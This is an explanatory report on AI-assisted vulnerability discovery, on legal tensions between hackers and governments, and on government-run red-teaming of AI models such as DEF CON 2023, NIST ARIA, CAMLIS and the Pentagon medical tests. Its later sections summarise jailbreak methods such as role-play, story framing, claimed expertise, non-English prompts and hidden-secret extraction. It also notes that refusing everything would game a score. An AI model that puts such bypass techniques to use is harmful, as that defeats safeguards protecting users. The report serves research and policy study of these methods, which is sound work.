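All seven teams published their systems, as the rules required, but Chin and colleagues found more than half a year later that other people could hardly use them. Team Atlanta's system needed over 20 machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Every team had built its own version of the same supporting software, and nobody could easily combine one system's fuzzer with another's patcher.

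A group that includes members of Team Atlanta built OSS-CRS to try to solve this. It runs the systems on an ordinary computer and limits how much each can spend on LLMs. The group moved three of Team Atlanta's bug-finding programs to it, each taking between one and a little over four days of work. On a single powerful machine, with a day and $50 of LLM use per project, they found ten new bugs, three of them high severity, in eight projects.

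The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, took on OSS-CRS in April 2026. It also set up a group to develop such tools and help maintainers use them. Woeste reports 25 vulnerabilities found with OSS-CRS in 16 projects; nine had been fixed and eight more confirmed. FuzzingBrain, which grew out of another finalist's system, had found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers had fixed 36. Woeste was promoting the work, but the maintainers' fixes are good evidence that many of the flaws mattered.

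DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million for using their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw, far more than the advertised cost of $152, although the $10,000 was an incentive and doesn't measure the cost of finding a flaw.

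Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such companies. Some did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits made more progress with medical devices, working with the Department of Health and Human Services. It had to build an entirely new system, though, because device makers usually supply software without its source code.

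### General-purpose models and the UK hackathons

Meanwhile, companies outside the contest were using AI to find software flaws on a larger scale. In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the Internet's traffic, announced twelve new vulnerabilities. AISLE's commercial AI system had found all twelve, according to a company post quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026).

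The British government tried general-purpose models on its own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, run jointly by the National Cyber Security Centre and the science and technology department, held weekly hackathons for a month. Teams from nine government organisations used models to search code the government had already made public. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, not counting the time of everyone who took part.

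One serious flaw was in the automation behind an important digital service. When someone commented on a proposed code change, a workflow copied part of the comment into a command, so a stranger could write a comment that the government's computer would run as code. An attacker might then have stolen passwords or tampered with the service's code. The housing office's web page had much the same flaw.

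The teams built their own methods. One ran conventional scanners first, then had a model examine the warnings, look for ways to combine the reported flaws into an attack, and discard the weak warnings. Another passed each finding through six AI stages, which were used to test one another's conclusions, and a person then checked every line. The centre concluded that this kind of structure mattered more than the choice of model, and that agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them.

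The centre said departments had fixed every critical weakness, along with high-risk ones they judged exploitable, but that some of the 407 were already known and covered by other safeguards. It did not publish how many were new or how many fell at each level of severity. Muncaster (2026) claimed more than the centre did, writing in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". The teams had searched only public code, which is easier to share with an AI company, and the centre planned to include private code in a second phase.

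### Did the contests lead to this?

The ability to find flaws at this scale comes mainly from commercial model development. The second contest's results suggest this. Nearly all the teams used models from the large AI companies, and Claude Code, which was not designed for security, repaired slightly more planted flaws than the simple security agent did. The British teams used commercial models and conventional scanners, and the centre's account does not mention DARPA's contests or the systems they produced.

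The contests contributed more to the methods for using AI models than to the models themselves. DARPA paid teams to build systems that prove a flaw exists with an input that triggers it, patch the flaw and test the patch before contacting a maintainer. OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain come directly from that work. The AI companies helped with the second contest and may have learned from it, but they have not shown how much, and they had strong commercial reasons to improve their models' coding skills anyway. The 2016 contest influenced today's tools less directly, since it took place before any of these models existed.

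Finalists from the second contest were unimpressed when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and called it too dangerous for general release. "This is the world that we've been living in for a while now," Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company could spend $50,000 or more on a commercial model and get little for it. But both work for firms with competing tools. The British teams' £13,000 bill also suggests that commercial models need not cost that much when people choose their targets carefully.

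### Is repair now the bottleneck?

Checking and repairing flaws is now the slowest part of securing open-source software. In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began that April, companies use Mythos to search their own software, and Anthropic searches open-source projects itself. By its own count, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects by May 22 and knew of 97 that had been fixed (Openwall, 2026). Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, according to *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026).

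About four months later, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings and only 202 fixes, or 0.8%. That percentage overstates the delay in repairs, because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 2,300 that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn or marked as duplicates, maintainers had fixed about 9%. Some of the rest were recent, and maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it. Still, there were two queues, one of possible flaws waiting for confirmation and one of confirmed flaws waiting for repair.

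In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Outsiders cannot judge unpublished findings, so the 26,153 findings should count only as possible flaws. The repair figures are easier to believe because curl's maintainers and the British teams describe the same pressure.

Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes about two weeks on average to patch. But like the average repair time on CISA's reporting platform, this figure presumably covers only flaws that have already been fixed. AI companies and the cloud provider AWS have put $12.5 million into helping open-source projects handle the surge of reports, according to AWS.

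AI can write many of the missing patches, and in the second contest the systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. A maintainer who accepts one must still check that it fixes the cause and leaves everything else working. The British departments fixed all their critical flaws because they owned the code, had staff assigned to it and dealt with the worst flaws first. A volunteer project may have none of those advantages. Hospitals and power companies face a further delay because they often run customised equipment, on which a patch is hard to test and may be impossible to install.

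## Why have hackers and governments distrusted each other?

Hackers have distrusted governments mainly because governments can prosecute them, exploit the flaws they report and collect their names. Officials have distrusted hackers because they cannot at first tell whether a stranger who breaks into a system is a criminal, and because published flaws embarrass the people in charge. Written permission and trusted intermediaries have eased the distrust inside organised programmes, but have done less for people who test systems, including AI models, without an invitation.

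### The fear of prosecution

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no exception for people who mean well. Someone who types a stray quotation mark into the housing office's web page may intend to report the flaw, but the owner never agreed to the test. Officials have reason to want a broad law, because a researcher's first probe looks like a criminal's. The act also lets some owners sue for their losses.

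In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, brought together companies, researchers and civil-liberties groups to study how people report software flaws. They surveyed 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States, for NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. Sixty per cent named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a software maker to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% generally coordinated with the maker or a third party, and 4% usually kept their findings to themselves.

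Among these researchers, then, fear more often made them hesitate to disclose than stopped them from disclosing. But the group recruited people through the press, social media and personal contacts, and it expected most of them to know about disclosure already. Anyone who had left the field because of a lawyer's letter would probably never have seen the survey. The questions were also about companies, which can sue researchers but not jail them.

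Poor communication also damaged trust. Of the researchers surveyed, 95% expected to be told when a flaw had been fixed, but only 58% had been told. More than a quarter had published a flaw because the maker missed a deadline for responding. Only 15% expected to be paid, while 70% expected regular updates on the flaw. An agency that can't afford bounties can therefore still earn some goodwill by keeping researchers informed.

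In a later survey, *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) asked 112 people, mostly security researchers and the rest journalists, about threats as well as fears. About half of the researchers had received a legal threat. Most threats went no further than a message or a lawyer's letter, and only 8% of those who reported threats against themselves or their employers also reported a lawsuit. People who have been threatened are more likely to answer such a survey, so the share across the whole field is probably lower than half. Still, 44% of respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work, and one researcher no longer submits anything under their own name.

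A case in Missouri shows how an official can see a researcher's help as a crime. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, noticed that a state website included teachers' Social Security numbers in its source code. The numbers did not appear on the screen, but any browser can display a page's source code. Renaud told the state, and the newspaper held its story until the state had protected the data.

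Governor Mike Parson called this hacking and referred it to a county prosecutor. He argued that Renaud had decoded personal information that the state never meant to give out. The numbers were encoded, but in a standard format that anyone can reverse without a password. The prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022, about four months after the governor's threat. Renaud had done what a disclosure policy requires of someone who finds a flaw, but the state had not promised any protection for doing so.

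### Who can give permission?

A sheriff jailed Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn for a security test they had permission to carry out. They worked for Coalfire, a security company that Iowa's court administration had hired to test its computer networks and buildings. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the contract allowed the testers to impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but barred them from forcing doors open or tampering with alarms.

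The state had authorised break-ins at five places. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), a state trooper came across the two men at one of them, checked their authorisation and let them carry on. Their contact found their business card on his desk the next morning and sent congratulations.

Early on September 11, 2019, they reached the Dallas County courthouse and found a door unlocked. They closed it, let it lock, and opened it again by slipping a plastic cutting board through the crack. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police. They showed the deputies a letter with the phone numbers of state employees who could vouch for them. The deputies called some of these employees, then told the pair they were free to go.

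Sheriff Chad Leonard then arrived and took the cutting board as a sign that they had forced a door. He also believed they had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. One official named in the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he didn't think the men had permission for physical break-ins. Leonard also insisted that only he could authorise a test of the courthouse, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The two men spent nearly 24 hours in jail, and the county charged them with burglary, a felony. They say that Leonard did not tell the magistrate whom they were working for, and that she later attested she would probably have released them if she had known.

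The state did not fully support its own contractors. SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* reports that the state's judicial branch said the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. Court officials also said they had not expected tests outside business hours. The testers reply that the state had specifically asked for covert entry at night. The contract supports their broader claim that the test included physical entry, since it allowed them to trick their way into restricted areas. It is less clear whether opening a door with a cutting board counts as forced entry.

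State senators were angry that a branch of government had, as one of them put it, paid a company to commit crimes. Another said the test had endangered the contractors, the police and the public. That concern was fair, because deputies answering an alarm at night can't know whether the intruders are harmless.

Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, said the state had asked the company not to warn local police and had never warned them itself. He also said his company had not understood that the state owned some things at the courthouse and the county owned others. Chris Nickerson, who ran another testing firm, put much of the blame on testing companies. He thought they should teach customers to ask whether the state, the city and the building's owner all agree to a test.

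Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them on January 30, 2020. Coalfire's announcement, *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020), credited the sheriff with trying to protect the county. The two men sued, and the county settled in January 2026 for $600,000. They say Iowa had meanwhile passed restrictions that "dramatically limit proactive security testing". They now run a company that sells such tests, so they have an interest in the matter but would also know the restrictions' effect well.

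Much of this dispute was between two parts of government. The state had hired the testers in good faith but could not give permission on the county's behalf. The same problem arises online when an agency's website runs on a company's computers, as some of the Commerce Department's websites did. A safe harbour protects testers only from those who signed it, so it protects them better when every owner of what is being tested has signed and someone who knows about the test can be reached at any hour.

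### What happens to a flaw after the government learns of it

Governments protect some computers and break into others, so a hacker who reports a flaw in widely used software to a US agency may wonder whether the government will tell the software's maker or use the flaw for spying.

The US government decides such questions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. Representatives of several agencies consider how many people depend on the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence or law enforcement. They then decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for a time. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, also administers the process.

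The best-known warning against keeping software flaws secret is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency used it for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. In May, an attack called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking up computers whose owners had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals.

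Officials defend secrecy by arguing that intelligence agencies need some flaws to watch hostile states, and that those states will not give up theirs. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how long the agency used each flaw before disclosing it, and one retained flaw can do more harm than hundreds of minor ones. An agency may also lose control of a flaw it keeps, as happened with EternalBlue.

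This concern applies only weakly to Hack the Pentagon. Its participants reported flaws in the Defense Department's own websites, and the department had good reason to fix them. The concern is more reasonable when someone finds a flaw in software that foreign governments also use.

### Names on a list

In July 2012 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, spoke at DEF CON and asked the audience to help secure the Internet. He also denied that the agency kept files on millions of Americans. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which showed that the agency had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A month later Jeff Moss, DEF CON's founder, asked federal employees to stay away from that year's convention.

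Moss himself advised the government as a member of an advisory council to the Department of Homeland Security, and he presented the request as a temporary separation to let tempers cool. Federal employees had attended DEF CON for years, and hackers there had a running joke of trying to spot them. The conference sold badges for cash without asking for names, so regulars were used to meeting officials without giving their own names.

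Less than three years later, the Pentagon asked hackers to register. The U.S. Digital Service says HackerOne eased hackers' fear of being put in a government database, but the agency sponsored the program, and nobody counted the hackers who stayed away.

Registration excludes some people. In the NTIA survey, 14% of researchers actively preferred to remain anonymous when they reported a flaw. An unpaid disclosure channel suits them better than a bounty, because an agency that isn't paying them has less need to know who they are. An intermediary can keep names from an agency's general staff, but a court could order it to disclose them.

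### Voting machines and embarrassment

Officials also have something to lose when hackers work in public. In 2017 DEF CON's organisers bought used voting machines and invited anyone to attack them. Participants broke into some within hours. One machine had a flaw in its Windows software that had been publicly known for more than a decade.

The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members run elections in most states, objected the following year that conditions in the room did not resemble those of a real election. The hackers could take machines apart at leisure, with no poll workers watching and no seals to break. Election Systems & Software, a large voting machine manufacturer, warned that open events like this might help foreign spies.

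The officials were right that opening a machine on a table doesn't show that anyone could change an election result. An attacker would also have to reach enough machines and escape later checks. But the organisers had bought some of the machines second-hand, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same and study them in private. The tests showed that the machines had flaws, which their makers needed to know about however likely an attack was.

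Officials who fear that a demonstration will weaken confidence in elections may dismiss a flaw as unrealistic instead of fixing it, while hackers who want attention may be tempted to exaggerate it. Both are better served when hackers report the flaw privately and a joint announcement follows. The manufacturer took a step toward this in 2020 by publishing its own disclosure policy.

### How far the law has changed

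Reforms since 2016 have helped some people who test without the permission that a bounty or disclosure policy gives.

The Supreme Court narrowed the anti-hacking act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are entitled to see.

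The decision makes it harder to treat every breach of an employer's or a website's rules as a federal crime. But the court left open whether a written rule is enough to put part of a computer off limits, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password. The decision also gives little protection to someone who tests the housing office's database and retrieves records that the page was supposed to withhold.

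In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

The policy binds federal prosecutors when they decide whether to bring charges, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. The department can also change it without asking Congress. It would not have protected Renaud or the two testers in Iowa, because they were in trouble with state or county officials. As a result, lawyers often still can't give researchers a definite answer about whether a test is legal.

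Copyright law has been a separate obstacle. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Princeton researchers once withdrew an accepted conference paper because the recording industry threatened to use this law against them. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one for security research took effect in 2016. It covered voting machines, so DEF CON's participants could examine them the next summer with less fear of a copyright claim.

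### Permission to test AI models

Most of these protections are for people who look for security flaws. An AI red-teamer may instead test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others, or whether it will explain how to make a poison. It is unclear whether these failures count as security flaws under the Justice Department's policy.

AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which red-teamers often have to attempt. A company can suspend the tester's account without going to court. For a researcher halfway through a study, losing access may matter more than a remote risk of prosecution.

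Researchers asked for a copyright exemption to cover this work, and the Justice Department supported the idea, but the Librarian of Congress declined to grant it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the problems researchers described came mostly from terms of service and account suspensions, rather than from the ban on bypassing digital locks. If so, an exemption would have removed only a small part of the risk, since a company could still have closed a tester's account.

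*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise researchers a legal safe harbour, like the one in a disclosure policy, and what it calls a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers from losing their accounts.

The second promise is harder to keep. A company that sees someone repeatedly asking for poison recipes can't easily tell whether that person is a researcher or plans to poison someone, just as the deputies in Iowa couldn't at first tell testers from burglars. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, and that companies could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspended. Vetting would spare the company from judging its own critics, but it would also bring back the registration that some hackers dislike, and it might exclude capable people who don't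 belong to an institution.

Companies have given selected people permission to test their models. In 2024, for example, Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty programme for finding ways around its models' safeguards. In such a programme, the company chooses both the testers and the subject, so someone who wants to study a failure it has not asked about still needs the kind of general promise that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

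### Who controls a flaw in the mathematics?

In December 2026 the question of who controls a finding arose between AI companies and the NSA. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the Internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced the weaknesses in a joint statement on December 5, saying that they were not an immediate threat and that the companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

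Ordinary disclosure works badly for a flaw like this. The housing office's programmer can correct a web page in an afternoon, but everyone who uses the weakened encryption has to switch to a different kind, because the flaw is in the mathematics. The new "post-quantum" standards, which mathematicians designed to resist future quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will be slower. If the companies published the details now, attackers could study them while organisations were still switching.

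Anthropic had been more open when less was at stake. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two attacks that affected no system in use. One was on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In December the two companies withheld their methods and even the exact dates of their discoveries.

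The government gave few details either. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued on December 2 with the White House cyber office (ONCD), said companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but did not name the cryptography. Without those details, people guessed, and some feared that banks were days or weeks from being exposed (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

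Even well-informed people disagreed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their views. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, advised people to assume that both main methods of web encryption were affected. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one common method was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for attacks too slow to be practical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a hurried upgrade, which costs more than a planned one and can knock important systems offline.

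The NSA also wanted control over the research itself. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the agency's request. One of the sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause and endorses the argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

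The agency was also considering new rules, according to the Reuters sources. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on encryption, and the NSA would see significant findings first. The rules would also limit what commercial users could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the companies' work. These are serious reasons to guard a finding that could expose private messages and bank transfers before their owners can protect them.

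They are weaker reasons for stopping the research. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, because nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The other said that some non-American cryptographers might have their own results classified and lose the right to read them. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack common encryption, so outside researchers who want to test a cipher for honest reasons may get the same refusals as criminals.

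Giving the NSA a first look at findings would revive the suspicion that EternalBlue left behind, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into other people's. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can answer. In December the agency urged organisations to change their encryption, earlier than the companies had expected it to. That counts somewhat in its favour, since an agency that mainly wanted to keep exploiting the old encryption would be unlikely to do so. But outsiders would have no way to check what it did with the next finding.

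Soghoian would rather have NIST speak for the government and have independent cryptographers briefed and free to talk. NIST sets civilian encryption standards but doesn't break codes, so it has less reason to want a weakness kept quiet. NIST's own statement, posted late on December 3, didn't name any algorithms either.

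## What happened when governments invited outsiders to test AI models?

Outsiders found failures in AI models at every event that the US and Singaporean governments backed between 2023 and 2026. Organisers have published much less about whether anyone fixed those failures. Participants had permission to test the models, which independent testers often lack. They included people whom AI companies seldom hire as testers, such as military doctors, linguists and an 11-year-old.

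### The 2023 event at DEF CON

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading AI companies would let the public attack their chatbots at that summer's DEF CON. The companies agreed to take part only after the White House got involved, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. AI Village, which is part of DEF CON, organised the event with two outside groups, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. Alan Mislove, of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that his office helped design the tasks. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, went on to help run four of the later exercises.

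Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part in 50-minute sessions. SeedAI flew in 220 of them, students from 18 states. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models, and Scale AI built the testing platform, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers hid which model was which.

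Participants chose from 21 tasks, each tied to a principle in the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They could try to extract a hidden credit card number, for example, or get a model to make an arithmetic error, invent a place, misstate the law or endorse a stereotype. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation and earned points if the graders accepted it. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

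Some tasks were much easier to grade than others. Judges could easily tell whether a model had revealed a credit card number. Another task was to make a model say that one group of people was less valuable than another, and one participant got a model to say that doctors had more value than other professions. Some judges thought this was a harmless remark about the usefulness of doctors' work, but Chowdhury thought the model was ranking people.

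The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%, although the slides give 45.39%. People submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so neither percentage measures how often the models failed. Participants also preferred some tasks, with 2,350 conversations on the credit card task and only 191 on the task about models that treat people inconsistently in trying to avoid bias.

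The most useful finding was that successful attacks often looked like ordinary use. Asking a model to play a role, asking it to write a story and claiming expertise all worked well. One participant posed as a historian and persisted until a model misstated a constitutional amendment. The organisers concluded that people could do the same by accident, since they naturally tell a chatbot who they are and what they believe. The models usually matched the harmfulness of what a user wrote, but did not push users towards more extreme views. These conclusions come from the organisers' report, whose summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

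The report came out in April 2024, about eight months after the event. Its authors included employees of Cohere and Google, and all the participating companies could review it before publication. The organisers also released the conversations to researchers, but without the developers' names, so researchers could not tell whose protections had worked. Some companies had supplied a model with almost no safety training, while others had added several layers of protection. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

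Mislove had written that the companies would receive the data so they could improve their models. The organisers' summary mentions no improvement that any company had made by the following spring. The format did change the next year, when the contest required formal reports of flaws. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes that contest as "less flashy and more procedural".

### NIST's test with television spoilers

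In autumn 2024 NIST tried out Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a way of measuring AI risks. Humane Intelligence recruited the public testers. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that any adult living in the United States could join online, that 457 enrolled, and that the testers attacked three LLMs. In an abstract, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues at NIST count seven applications from five organisations. The public may have tested only some of these, or several may have used the same model.

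NIST (2025) used low-stakes tasks as stand-ins for more serious problems. Testers tried to make one chatbot reveal the plot of a television series, which represented private or dangerous information. They tried to make another suggest a meal that broke the user's dietary rules, which represented problems with personalisation such as bias, and a third give false travel advice, which represented confident falsehoods.

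Testing whether chatbots would give away sitcom endings let NIST invite outsiders without asking them to search for anything dangerous. But developers put much more effort into training models to withhold dangerous information than to withhold plots, so the pilot could not show whether a chatbot that gives away a plot would still protect a medical record.

A chatbot also failed if it withheld something it was allowed to say. Without this rule, a chatbot that refused every request would have had a perfect score. Similarly, a program in DARPA's 2016 contest lost points if it stopped doing its job.

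Testers competed for points, and NIST separately had annotators read 508 conversations and judge whether a chatbot had broken its rules. In 741 judgements, the annotators found a violation 185 times, found none 445 times, and could not decide 111 times (15%). In a smaller set that NIST calls "calibrated", 49 of 267 judgements were that a rule had been broken. Trained readers often couldn't decide whether a chatbot had spoiled a television series, and they will probably find bias harder to judge.

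NIST also tested the applications with prewritten questions and with ordinary users who weren't trying to break anything. It combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' opinions into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published these three examples:

| Application | Prewritten questions | Public red-teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
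| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Red-teamers exposed problems in the travel adviser that the prewritten questions had mostly missed. But the meal planner did far worse on its handful of prewritten questions than against red-teamers. The television guide scored worst with ordinary users, mainly because of their own opinions of it. These are only three examples from a small pilot, but they don't suggest that red-teamers always find more problems than a cheap set of prewritten questions.

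NIST published its account in November 2025, about 13 months after the testing. The follow-up it describes is a plan to improve the scoring method by measuring uncertainty and giving some answers more weight than others.

### The report that never appeared

Humane Intelligence chose testers from the ARIA pilot's 30 highest scorers for a second exercise in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, during the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS). Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom helped run these exercises, identify the sponsor only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on a *Wired* investigation, describes the exercise as part of NIST's programme.

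Four companies had applied to have their systems tested. Meta entered its Llama model, which anyone can download. The other systems were Anote's platform for building AI models, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Over two days, two teams tried to make these systems misbehave in six categories of risk. The organisers based the categories on AI 600-1, NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, and asked the teams to judge how useful the guide was for red-teaming.

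The participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Systems disclosed personal data, helped with cyberattacks or, when addressed in certain languages other than English, offered information about joining terrorist groups. Hack the Pentagon had turned up a similar number of flaws, 138, but the Defense Department had removed the duplicates and repaired the rest. The public accounts of CAMLIS don't explain how the organisers counted or ranked the findings, so the 139 could be separate problems or many variations on a few.

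Participants also found some of the categories in AI 600-1 too vague to apply. The accounts don't list those categories, but unhealthy emotional attachment to a chatbot, one of the harms in AI 600-1, illustrates the problem. A tester can easily see that a chatbot has disclosed someone's address, but no single affectionate reply proves that a user would become dependent, so two careful testers might classify the same conversation differently. Kennedy and colleagues likewise argue that popular lists of AI risks are too general to use without adapting them to the place and culture where people will use the system.

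The participants and organisers wrote a report, but it never came out. One participant, who writes on a Williams College website, confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025). The participant noted that "it was January 2025", the month Donald Trump returned to office, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. In *Red Teaming 2*, the same participant recalled meeting people from NIST, CISA and the White House at the event, so several parts of the government knew about it.

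*Wired* reported the story in August 2025. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told the magazine that the report went unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared this with the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. An anonymous participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help build weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment.

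There is good evidence that nobody published the report, but weaker evidence about why. Unnamed people offered several explanations, and no official has confirmed any of them. If the main account is right, officials may have decided not to publish it before the new administration took office, because they expected an objection rather than because they were ordered not to.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that called for this kind of red-teaming, but it also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

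Company representatives had attended the exercise, so they may have learned enough to fix their own systems. Other people who used those systems learned nothing until *Wired*'s article appeared ten months later. When Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise that October, they called the results "scientifically significant" but gave no figures.

### Doctors test chatbots for the Pentagon

The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, has run at least two crowdsourced tests of AI. In the first, in spring 2024, it paid participants a bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. In January 2025, it announced the results of the second, which Humane Intelligence ran.

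The second exercise drew more than 200 volunteers, including clinicians and healthcare analysts who worked for the military. They tested three popular LLMs on summarising doctors' notes and answering medical questions. All the cases were fictional, to protect patients.

Medical staff are well suited to this work because they can spot many failures that would look fine to anyone else. Suppose a model summarises two sets of notes that differ only in the patient's sex, and leaves the chest pain out of the woman's summary. Every sentence in that summary would still be fluent and true. A doctor would notice the omission, and could compare many such pairs to show whether the model made it regularly.

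The CDAO counted over 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", including demographic biases that could affect military healthcare. It did not explain how it had scored the findings, how serious they were or how many were duplicates. It also refused to name the models. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*, 2025) that hiding the names prevented bias during the evaluation. That is a good reason to hide them from testers, but only until testing ends. A hospital using one of the three models could not tell from the announcement whether it had a problem.

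The office promised to turn the findings into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases that it could run on future products, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department. Either could affect what the military buys, but the officials did not identify any product that the department had rejected or changed because of the exercise.

### Singapore tests for local stereotypes

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wanted to know whether AI models repeated stereotypes that testers in America or Europe might not recognise. With Humane Intelligence and partner institutes in nine Asian countries, it brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to Singapore in November 2024 to test the models. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

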